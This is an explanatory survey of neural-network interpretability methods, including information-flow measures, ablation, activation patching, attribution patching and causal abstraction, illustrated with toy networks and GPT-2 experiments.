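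They trained small classifiers on data with a built-in bias and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. Then they removed connections one at a time and measured how accuracy and bias changed. Bias here means the information about the protected attribute in the network's output. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change after its removal, for successive layers of connections. A negative value means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy or bias.

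| Network | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Income data, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Income data, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digit images, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

The prediction is useful in the early layers of the tiny networks but nearly useless in the digit network, which has only six units per hidden layer. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection rarely matters in a larger network. They attribute the weak results in the last layers to redundancy, since two output units encode the same yes-or-no answer. Some of the correlation may also come from the weights, because cutting a strong connection tends to have a larger effect regardless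 of what information it carries.

Flow worked better for choosing which weights to reduce. On the synthetic data, gradually reducing the weights with the most attribute flow relative to label flow lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by about 2 points. Choosing weights by the opposite ratio reduced accuracy and increased bias. In a test on the income data, choosing weights at random gave results between the two. Flow can therefore narrow down where to intervene, but the intervention is still needed to determine whether the network uses the variable there.

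### Relay information

M-information flow looks at the message and the activations but not at the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that includes all three. They divide a hidden layer into a set of units $Y_R$, which might relay information from the input to the output, and the remaining units $Y_0$. Relay information is what the input, the output and $Y_R$ all share, given the state of $Y_0$:

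$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0).$$

In their experiments $X_{\text{in}}$ is the correct label of an image and $X_{\text{out}}$ is the network's answer. One can write this three-way quantity as a difference between two ordinary ones,

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}} \mid Y_0) - I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}} \mid Y_R, Y_0).$$

If the input can affect the output only through the hidden layer, the last term is zero, because the state of the whole layer determines the output. Relay information then equals $I(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}} \mid Y_0)$, the information that the input and output share given the states of all units outside the set.

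The next table compares the measure for the XOR network with and without the conditioning, taking the correct answer as $X_{\text{in}}$. The last column gives the network's accuracy after a knockout, which fixes every unit in the set at 0.

| Units in the set | Without conditioning | With conditioning | Accuracy after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| h2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
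| h1 and h2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| h2, h3 and h4 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| h3 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| h4 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

Unit h4 scores zero in both columns, which is an improvement on M-information flow. The two versions disagree about the duplicates h1 and h2. Without conditioning, each unit gets the full score because it carries enough information to determine the answer. With conditioning, each scores zero alone because the other already supplies the answer, and only the pair scores 1 bit. The conditional scores match the knockouts here, since removing either duplicate does no harm but removing both makes the network answer 0 every time.

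The match depends on the network reading both copies. If h2 had no outgoing weight, the output would still be correct on every input, so the activations and information measures would all stay the same. Knocking out h1 would then reduce accuracy to 50%, but its conditional relay information would still be 0. Hintze and Adami introduced the conditioning to avoid crediting inert units that merely copy a relay. Here it also removes the credit from the relay itself, because the activations don't show which copy the network reads.

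### Searching for the relay set

A layer with N units has $2^N - 1$ non-empty sets of units, too many to check unless the layer is small. Hintze and Adami use a greedy search instead. It starts with every unit in $Y_R$, tries moving each one to $Y_0$, and makes the move that leaves the most relay information. It repeats this until one unit is left in $Y_R$. For 20 units, this takes 210 evaluations instead of 1,048,575.

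Hintze and Adami warn that redundancy can mislead the search. If two units are copies, removing either one loses no information, so the search has no basis for choosing between them and there may be no unique answer. This is true of the measure without conditioning, which their appendix uses in its proof, but not of their conditional formula. In the XOR network, moving h1 into $Y_0$ reduces the relay information of the remaining units to 0, as the fourth row of the table shows. The search therefore moves h3 and h4 first and starts losing information only when it reaches the pair h1 and h2. So the search finds both copies with conditioning but keeps an arbitrary one without it.

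They tested the method on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. They trained one in the usual way, to 96% accuracy. They assembled the other, the composite network, from ten separate networks with two hidden units each. Each of these had learned to detect a single digit, and no further training followed. The composite network therefore has a known answer, at least roughly: each digit has its own pair of units. (The pair for 1 may still respond to a 7, because the images look alike.)

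The method identified the right pairs in the composite network, apart from some sampling noise, but found no such modules in the ordinary network. There, information about each digit was spread across many units, and many of the units that relayed information were not essential on their own.

Hintze and Adami then knocked out sets of units and compared the damage with relay information, using a regression that controlled for set size. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage for the composite network and at least 45% for the ordinary one. These results support the measure reasonably well, but the support is weaker for the ordinary network, which is more realistic and has only 20 hidden units.

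They also checked the greedy search against every possible set in the 20-unit layer. Fewer than 0.9% of the roughly one million sets matched or beat its choice, though 0.9% is still more than 9,000 sets. The greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits on a desktop computer, and the exhaustive search took about 24 hours. Since the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of units, they estimate that the greedy search could handle 1,000 units in a day. This estimate covers only computing time, and the amount of data may be a tighter limit.

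### Estimating information from samples

All of these measures require probabilities, which researchers must estimate from samples. Hintze and Adami reduce each unit's activation to one of two values with a clustering algorithm. Even so, 20 units have about a million (2²⁰) possible states, and there are only 60,000 training images. Most states never appear in the sample, and many of the others appear only once. A state that appears once seems to determine its label perfectly, so undersampling tends to inflate estimates of information.

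Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their sample falls far short of the standard rule of thumb, but they argue that the layer uses few of its possible states. They measured its entropy at 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common states. If that is right, the sample is more than large enough. But the figure almost exactly equals the entropy of the digit labels, and a 20-unit layer in a network that still makes mistakes is unlikely to match the labels so closely, so the estimate is worth checking again.

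Another problem with M-information flow is that it requires a search over sets of signals for every signal. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that this search becomes impractical with more than five or six fully connected nodes, although sparse connections help. Each set also needs its own statistical test. With thousands of tests, some will indicate flow by chance, and a correction strict enough to prevent this may hide real flow.

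The pruning experiments avoided direct estimation by training classifiers to predict the message from activations. For a message that is a fair bit, a classifier with accuracy a guarantees at least

$$1 - H_b(a) \text{ bits}, \qquad H_b(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

so 90% accuracy implies at least 0.53 bits. This brings back the dependence on a probe. A linear classifier performs at chance on B in the XOR network and would give an estimate of 0 bits where the true value is 1. Venkatesh and colleagues met the same problem on their synthetic data, where linear classifiers did badly and they had to use nonlinear ones. The guarantee also disappears for conditional information, which they calculated as the difference between two such lower bounds.

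### Networks without noise

A trained network usually gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. If the inputs are continuous and different inputs always lead to different hidden states, the hidden state determines the input exactly, and their mutual information is infinite. This is true of any such layer, whatever it computes, so mutual information can't distinguish one such layer from another.

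Estimates of how much information a unit carries about the input are finite because researchers sort activations into bins, and the choice of bins determines the result. If an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bins have width 1/8, a unit that outputs x appears to carry 3 bits about the input. A unit that outputs x/8 appears to carry none, because its output always falls in the same bin, although that output determines x just as exactly.

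Researchers have disagreed about whether layers first gain information about the input during training and later discard it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) recount in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that a 2017 study of small networks found such a compression phase, while a 2018 study found none in networks with ReLU units. A later review concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affected such results.

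*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) proposes a way to do without bins. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as the on-off pattern stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns therefore divide the input space into regions. Let Π be the region of an input, T the activations in a layer and Y the correct label. Applying the chain rule to I(Y; Π, T) in two ways gives

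$$I(Y;\Pi) + I(Y;T \mid \Pi) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;\Pi \mid T).$$

The first term on the left is the information that the choice of region gives about the label. It involves only discrete quantities, so researchers can estimate it by counting how many inputs with each label fall in each region. The second term is the extra information that the activations give about the label once the region is known. The last term on the right is the information about the label that is in the region but that the activations alone don't preserve.

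On 75 small networks, the region-based estimates agreed closely with three established estimators, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92. But like those estimators, they are unreliable when there are too few samples. When almost every input falls in its own region, the estimate rises to the full entropy of the labels, regardless of what the network has learned. Standard bias corrections do not fix this. Merging regions with nearly the same linear function helped for hidden layers of 15 units but made almost no difference for layers of 50.

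A control with shuffled labels shows that these figures can mislead. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports that, on a synthetic task with seven classes, a network with 25 units per layer trained on randomly shuffled labels still carried an estimated 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits of information about the true labels. Its accuracy on the true labels was 15.9%, barely above chance. Inputs of the same class lie close together, so any sufficiently fine division of the input space correlates with the class. In the extreme case of the XOR network, each of the eight inputs gives a different on-off pattern, so the pattern carries full information about all 256 functions of the input.

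### Larger networks

Sliced mutual information is a popular shortcut for large layers. It projects both quantities onto random directions, measures the information between the resulting pairs of single numbers, and averages the results. This takes far fewer samples, but Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) show in *Curse of Slicing* that the sliced measure can move in the opposite direction to mutual information. In their example, each entry in a list of d numbers correlates with the matching entry in a second list. The true mutual information grows in proportion to d, while the sliced version falls towards zero. Even when the two lists become identical, the sliced version cannot exceed 3/(d − 1) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

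Sliced information also increases with repetition. Replacing every entry in each list with a copy of its first entry lowers the mutual information but raises the sliced version. A researcher who used it to compare layers could therefore mistake many copies of one variable for a richer representation. Semenenko and colleagues show that choosing the most informative directions instead of random ones does not remove the problem, because those directions still cover only part of the dependence.

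To study large networks, Spiridonov and colleagues used linear reconstruction instead of measuring mutual information. They studied nine image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct patches of the layer's input from its output. They measured R², the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers. Using patches keeps the decoder small even when the layer is large.

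In seven of the nine networks, the first layer whose filters cover more than one position had a recoverability score close to 1.0, and the last such layer scored between 0.1 and 0.4. How strongly a layer compresses its input predicted the score more consistently than its depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues also tested each layer with random weights. Training raised recoverability in some networks and lowered it in others, so a low score alone does not show that a network has learned to discard information.

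The method can show how much of its input a layer preserves, but it is poorly suited to finding the variables a task depends on. R² gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the input, and a variable that determines the output may account for very little of that variance.

Recurrent networks raise a further difficulty for both flow and relay measures. M-information flow can in principle handle them by treating each time step as another layer and a unit's memory as a signal the unit sends to itself. The researcher must then record every such signal and collect enough runs to estimate the information at each step. Hintze and Adami left recurrent networks to future work, but they expected inert copies of relay units to be more common there than in their digit networks. When such copies exist, conditioning can reduce the information attributed to the unit that the network uses.

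## Parts whose change alters the output

Researchers can test which of the XOR network's duplicates, h1 and h2, the output depends on by overwriting one of them and running the rest of the network. Recordings alone cannot show this dependence. Researchers overwrite parts of different sizes, including single units, the whole hidden state at one position in a text, and attention heads, which are the copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side in each layer of a transformer.

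### Ablation

Ablation replaces a part's activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. The researcher measures the network's score on a set of inputs, first normally and then with the replacement. Later layers compute as usual from the altered state. If the score drops, the network's performance depended on that part.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampled ablation copies it from a run on another input drawn at random. Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it has no special meaning inside a network. If a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, 0 is an extreme value, not an absence of information. The mean can be just as unnatural, such as 0.5 for a unit that only outputs 0 or 1. *Towards Automated Circuit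 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other inputs because they stay closer to states the network produces.

The choice matters even in the XOR network. The table gives its accuracy after each kind of ablation.

| Units ablated | Zero | Mean (0.5) | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| h1 and h2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| h3 or h4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

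As in the earlier knockouts, zeroing h1 alone changes nothing. Resampling h1 does change the output, because it sometimes sets h1 to 1 when the right answer is 0. Zeroing both h1 and its duplicate makes the network always output 0, while setting both to their mean makes it always output 1. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the errors occur on opposite inputs, so a researcher who tested only inputs whose answer is 0 would see no effect from zeroing the pair.

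### Activation patching

Ablation destroys everything a part carries. When a language model reads "The Colosseum is in", its hidden states reflect that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these could spoil the answer "Rome". Activation patching changes only what differs between two chosen inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure roughly as follows:

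1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other part of interest.

A source prompt about the Colosseum in Italian would instead trace where the model represents the language.

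The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Write Y(x, M(x′)) for this measure when the network runs on x while part M keeps its value from x′. The indirect effect of M is

$$\text{IE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')),$$

averaged over many pairs. It is the change in output caused by switching the input from x to x′ for M alone.

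Researchers often call x the clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and x′ the corrupted one. The formula then describes noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to see what comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the full difference,

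$$\frac{Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')}{Y(x) - Y(x')},$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Suppose we patch the XOR network using random pairs of inputs. Without a patch, the output matches the source's answer on 50% of pairs. Patching h1 alone raises this to 75%. A 1 from the source always makes the output 1, but after a 0 the output still depends on the base's h2. Patching both duplicates gives the source's answer on 100% of pairs. Patching h3 or h4 leaves the figure at 50%, so patching avoids the error that probes and M-information flow produced with the unread copy of A.

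### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part and every pair, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let h be a part's activation in the base run and δ the change that the patch would make to it. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla Y(h),$$

where the gradient ∇Y(h) gives the rate at which the output measure changes as h changes. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, give estimates for every part, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain.

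The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two values, and can be far off otherwise. Suppose the XOR network had a smooth output, σ(20(h1 + h2 − 0.5)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. With both duplicates at 0, patching h1 to 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But attribution patching estimates the effect as only 0.0009, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point.

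Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the whole path:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla Y(h + t\delta)\,dt.$$

When only one part is patched, the integral equals the exact effect. In practice, researchers approximate it with an average over a few points. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.998 in the example. With the network's original hard threshold, both methods give 0 because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

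Flat stretches also occur in real models. *AtP* (2024) describes how attribution patching overlooks parts that affect the output through saturated attention, where small changes to the inputs barely change the attention weights. The proposed correction recomputes these weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after that.

Syed and colleagues tested a small model on completing Python documentation and found that attribution scores correlated only weakly with exact patching effects (R² = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in attribution scores for the five parts with the largest true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task. Most of the error came from curvature in the later layers, so corrections based only on the patched unit's own curve did not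 help.

Ten-point integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% on a name task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. On factual recall, the method left errors of 32 to 64% in three small models, which suggests that ten points were too few there. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters. They propose a correction that uses second derivatives and takes less compute, and a reliability score, which is the size of this correction divided by the original estimate. A high score marks a part for closer checking. In one model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large.

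Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist parts, and exact patching should follow for any that matter to the conclusion. The shortlist can still miss an important part. On the GPT-2 task, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Even exact effects can mislead when another part does the same job. If the XOR network's clean answer is 1 and its corrupted answer is 0, noising h1 changes nothing and denoising h1 restores the answer completely. If the clean answer is 0, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to describe the general pattern. Noising one part at a time misses both parts when either is enough to produce the output, and denoising one at a time misses both when the output needs both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends both noising and denoising, then combining the results.

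Redundancy in the XOR network is constant, since both duplicates are always active. In transformers, later layers can also change their output to compensate for damage to an earlier part, which is known as self-repair. The best-studied case is the GPT-2 name task, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads partly compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating a part therefore usually still has a visible effect, but the part looks less important than it is.

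One remedy is to ablate suspected substitutes together, as with h1 and h2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did this with the name movers. With the name movers ablated, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in logit difference. But three of the four heads that an earlier study had described as behaving like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so "backup" may be the wrong word for them. It is also hard to know which groups to try, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more.

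Path patching addresses self-repair more directly. It sends the changed value to only one chosen later part, or only to the output, and gives everything else its normal input, so the layers in between have no change to compensate for.

### Interactions between parts

Redundancy is a special case of a wider problem: the effect of one part can depend on the state of all the others. Noising measures a part's effect while the rest of the network processes the clean input, and denoising measures it while the rest processes the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two the interaction,

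$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

For h1, with a clean answer of 1 and a corrupted answer of 0, the denoising effect is 1, the noising effect is 0 and the interaction is −1. A name mover in GPT-2 small shows nearly the same pattern. Its effect was 2.575 by denoising, which ranked it 1st, but 0.294 by noising, which ranked it 12th. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Denoising one of them alone does almost nothing, because the parts that use its signal are still processing a prompt with no repeated name. Neither direction gives a ranking that is safe to use alone.

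The effects of ablating individual parts are also not additive. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

Noising and denoising agree more when the original and corrupted prompts are similar. When the corrupted prompt changed a single word from singular to plural, the two methods' rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. When it replaced every name, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. But similar prompts can miss relevant heads. Swapping the two names, for example, would push four heads that help detect the repetition out of the top 26. It is sensible to report both directions and to treat a large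 gap between them as a sign that the part's role depends on the rest of the network.

Tests on artificial networks can hide all this. Of 129 small programs compiled into transformers, 99 showed no interaction at any part.

### The choice of pairs and metric

A patch can reveal only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not parts that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

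Zhang and Nanda saw the consequences in the name task. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every version of patching detected all three. They recommend trying several corruptions that each change a different property.

A part can also be missed because of the metric. Two heads in GPT-2 small push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them should lower the probability of the right one. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, that probability was already 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could barely fall, and one of the two heads went undetected. Both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference. Probability also distorts positive effects, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point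 or by 40, depending on where it started.

Logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like a recovery, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds the control of patching unrelated states to see whether they also "restore" the behaviour.

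### States the network never produces

Patching h1 alone often makes h1 and h2 differ, which no input does. The network's behavior in that state depends on details that otherwise make no difference. If its output threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, every activation and output would stay the same on all eight inputs, because h1 + h2 is always 0 or 2. But zeroing h1 would then reduce accuracy to 50% instead of leaving it at 100%. Patching both duplicates together avoids this problem, because every resulting combination of A XOR B, C and A also occurs on some input without patching.

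Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Patching any choice of units between any two natural states is guaranteed to give another natural state only if every combination of the units' natural values is itself a natural state. A circular cloud of states fails this test, for example, because combining the rightmost point's horizontal position with the top point's vertical position gives a point outside the circle.

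They then measured divergence in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. All three moved the states further from the natural distribution than natural samples differed from each other. This shows that divergence is common across methods, but not what share of published results it affects.

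Zhang and Nanda had earlier found signs of the same problem when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings. The name-mover heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in the text instead, the heads kept their normal pattern with the roles reversed, so they recommend corrupting prompts with real words rather than noise.

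Divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. It causes harm when the unnatural state activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues built a circuit of three ReLU units that outputs class A when their sum is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate either the first unit or the second. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B input changed the output to A, as expected. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the whole score came from the third unit, which no natural input activates, rather than from the circuit's normal mechanism.

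A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it would mislead someone explaining how the network normally recognises class A. Such a pathway can also have no visible effect in the contexts tested and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far interventions move the network's states and repeating the interventions in varied contexts. They also showed that an added training penalty can keep learned interventions closer to natural states, though smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

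### Scoring detectors of harmful divergence

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) got around this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. They then tested interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". An intervention that gave the expected answer only with the pathways on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

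The table gives AUROC scores for how well four detectors picked out these cases among successful interventions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the score ranges are across models and tasks. A "visible" pathway pushes individual units outside their natural ranges, while an "in-range" pathway keeps each unit within its natural range and makes only the combination unusual.

| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
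|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding the unnatural part of the state to natural runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing later units into their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later layers towards nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched location is often misleading, because wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen's own detector, in the last two rows, works further downstream. It reruns the patched network with later units held to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the support for that answer disappears. Its high scores on visible pathways are partly due to its design, since it detects the same kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. No detector reliably passed the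 harder in-range test.

They also checked the models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on units outside their natural ranges. This is mildly reassuring about pathways that rely on out-of-range units, but the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted in-range cases, so it provides almost no evidence about in-range pathways. Results from planted pathways also don't show how often training produces hidden ones.

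### From an effect to a variable

Even if a patch avoids all of these problems and replacing one hidden state reliably turns "Rome" into "Paris", the state may hold the landmark, its city, or just the word the model is about to output. All three differ between the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, so patching any of them would give the same result. A different base prompt can distinguish some of these possibilities. Applying the same patch while the model completes "The country where the Colosseum stands is" should change the answer to "France" if the state holds the landmark or the city, but not if it holds only the word "Paris". A question about the building's age would then help distinguish the landmark from the city.

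Patching a large part also copies everything in it. Copying all four hidden units of the XOR network gives the source's answer every time, but it copies C and the unread A along with A XOR B. Smaller patches can narrow this down when the variable has its own units. When the variable lies along a direction across many units, researchers must first find that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping a whole state involves no learning, whereas a learned direction can produce effects that swapping the natural states does not.

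## Variables matched to a hypothesised algorithm

A patch that changes a network's answer from "Rome" to "Paris" doesn't show what the patched state represents. One way to find out is to write down an algorithm the network might be following, work out what each patch should do if it is, and compare those predictions with the results. This method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains, where a few coarse variables have to summarise many fine-grained ones.

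### What it takes for an algorithm to match

An algorithm here is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and running the later rules as usual. A neural network can be described the same way, with its activations as the variables.

An alignment between the algorithm and the network assigns each variable X of the algorithm a set of network parts, Π_X, and a function τ_X that translates their activations into a value of X. In the bit-comparing network that Geiger and colleagues built, for example, Π is a pair of ReLU units and τ checks whether their activations are equal.

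The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Writing L for the network and H for the algorithm,

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention that the alignment can translate. Without interventions, the equation only requires the two to agree on ordinary inputs, which many different algorithms can manage. With interventions, they must also make the same mistakes when someone forces in a wrong value.

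### Swapping the carry in 17 + 25

An interchange intervention replaces some of the network's activations with their values from a run on another input, because researchers can't try every possible value and most values have no obvious counterpart in the algorithm. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to, with a variable for the carry. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

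On the base, the units digits sum to 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. On the source, they sum to 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Forcing the carry to 0 when the algorithm runs on the base leaves the units digit at 2 but changes the tens digit to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the algorithm outputs 32.

The researcher then runs the network on "30+47=" and saves the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry, say two directions in the hidden state at the second number. Next, the researcher runs the network on "17+25=" and overwrites the same features with the saved values. If the network outputs 32, this pair of inputs supports the alignment.

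The prediction is quite specific, because other contents would give other wrong answers:

| What the swapped features hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network reads | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The sum of the units digits | 37 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

A measure that recorded only whether the answer moved away from 42 would treat the last four rows alike.

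### Interchange intervention accuracy

One pair proves little, so researchers repeat the test over a set D of base and source pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{\Pi_X \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where the subscript means "with this part set to its value on s", and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise.

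The score needs a baseline because an alignment with features that don't affect the network's output would still score about 50% on random pairs of sums, if the network adds correctly. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time. When the carries match, the algorithm predicts that swapping them won't change the answer, so swapping features that have no effect will pass.

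The choice of pairs also affects which variables can be told apart. In a multiple-choice question, a model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. If the source differs from the base only in which option is right, swapping the position and swapping the letter predict the same output. Mueller and colleagues also change the letters so that the two predictions differ. They discard any pair on which the model gets the base or the source wrong, so that the model's mistakes aren't counted as failures of the hypothesis. A high score therefore doesn't show that the hypothesis explains the model's errors.

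### Learning where the variable lies

Swapping whole units fails if the network stores the variable along a direction that combines units. The tiny network described earlier, which tests whether p and q are both 1, has units 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q and a threshold of 1.8 on their sum. If the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = q = 1, swapping p should make the network fire. Copying only the first unit from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network doesn't fire. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead changes the units to 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network fires.

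Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. Choose the algorithm, one of its variables, a site in the network (such as one layer at one word) and a number k of directions.
2. Start with k random directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and write them as the columns of a table R.
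3. For each training pair, record the site's hidden states h_b on the base and h_s on the source. Rerun the base with h_b replaced by

$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

which takes the source's value along the k directions and keeps the base's value along all others.

4. Compare the network's output with the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
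5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the carry example, the training answer for 17 + 25 with a source of 30 + 47 would be 32. DAS is trained only on the answer expected after the swap, with no target values for the activations themselves.

In the paper, DAS was tested on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The hypothesised algorithm computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60, and the unit-based alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. Two other algorithms that also solve the task scored at most 0.99 and 0.52 in that layer.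 The one that scored 0.99 computes only the left relation, so it is part of the hypothesised algorithm.

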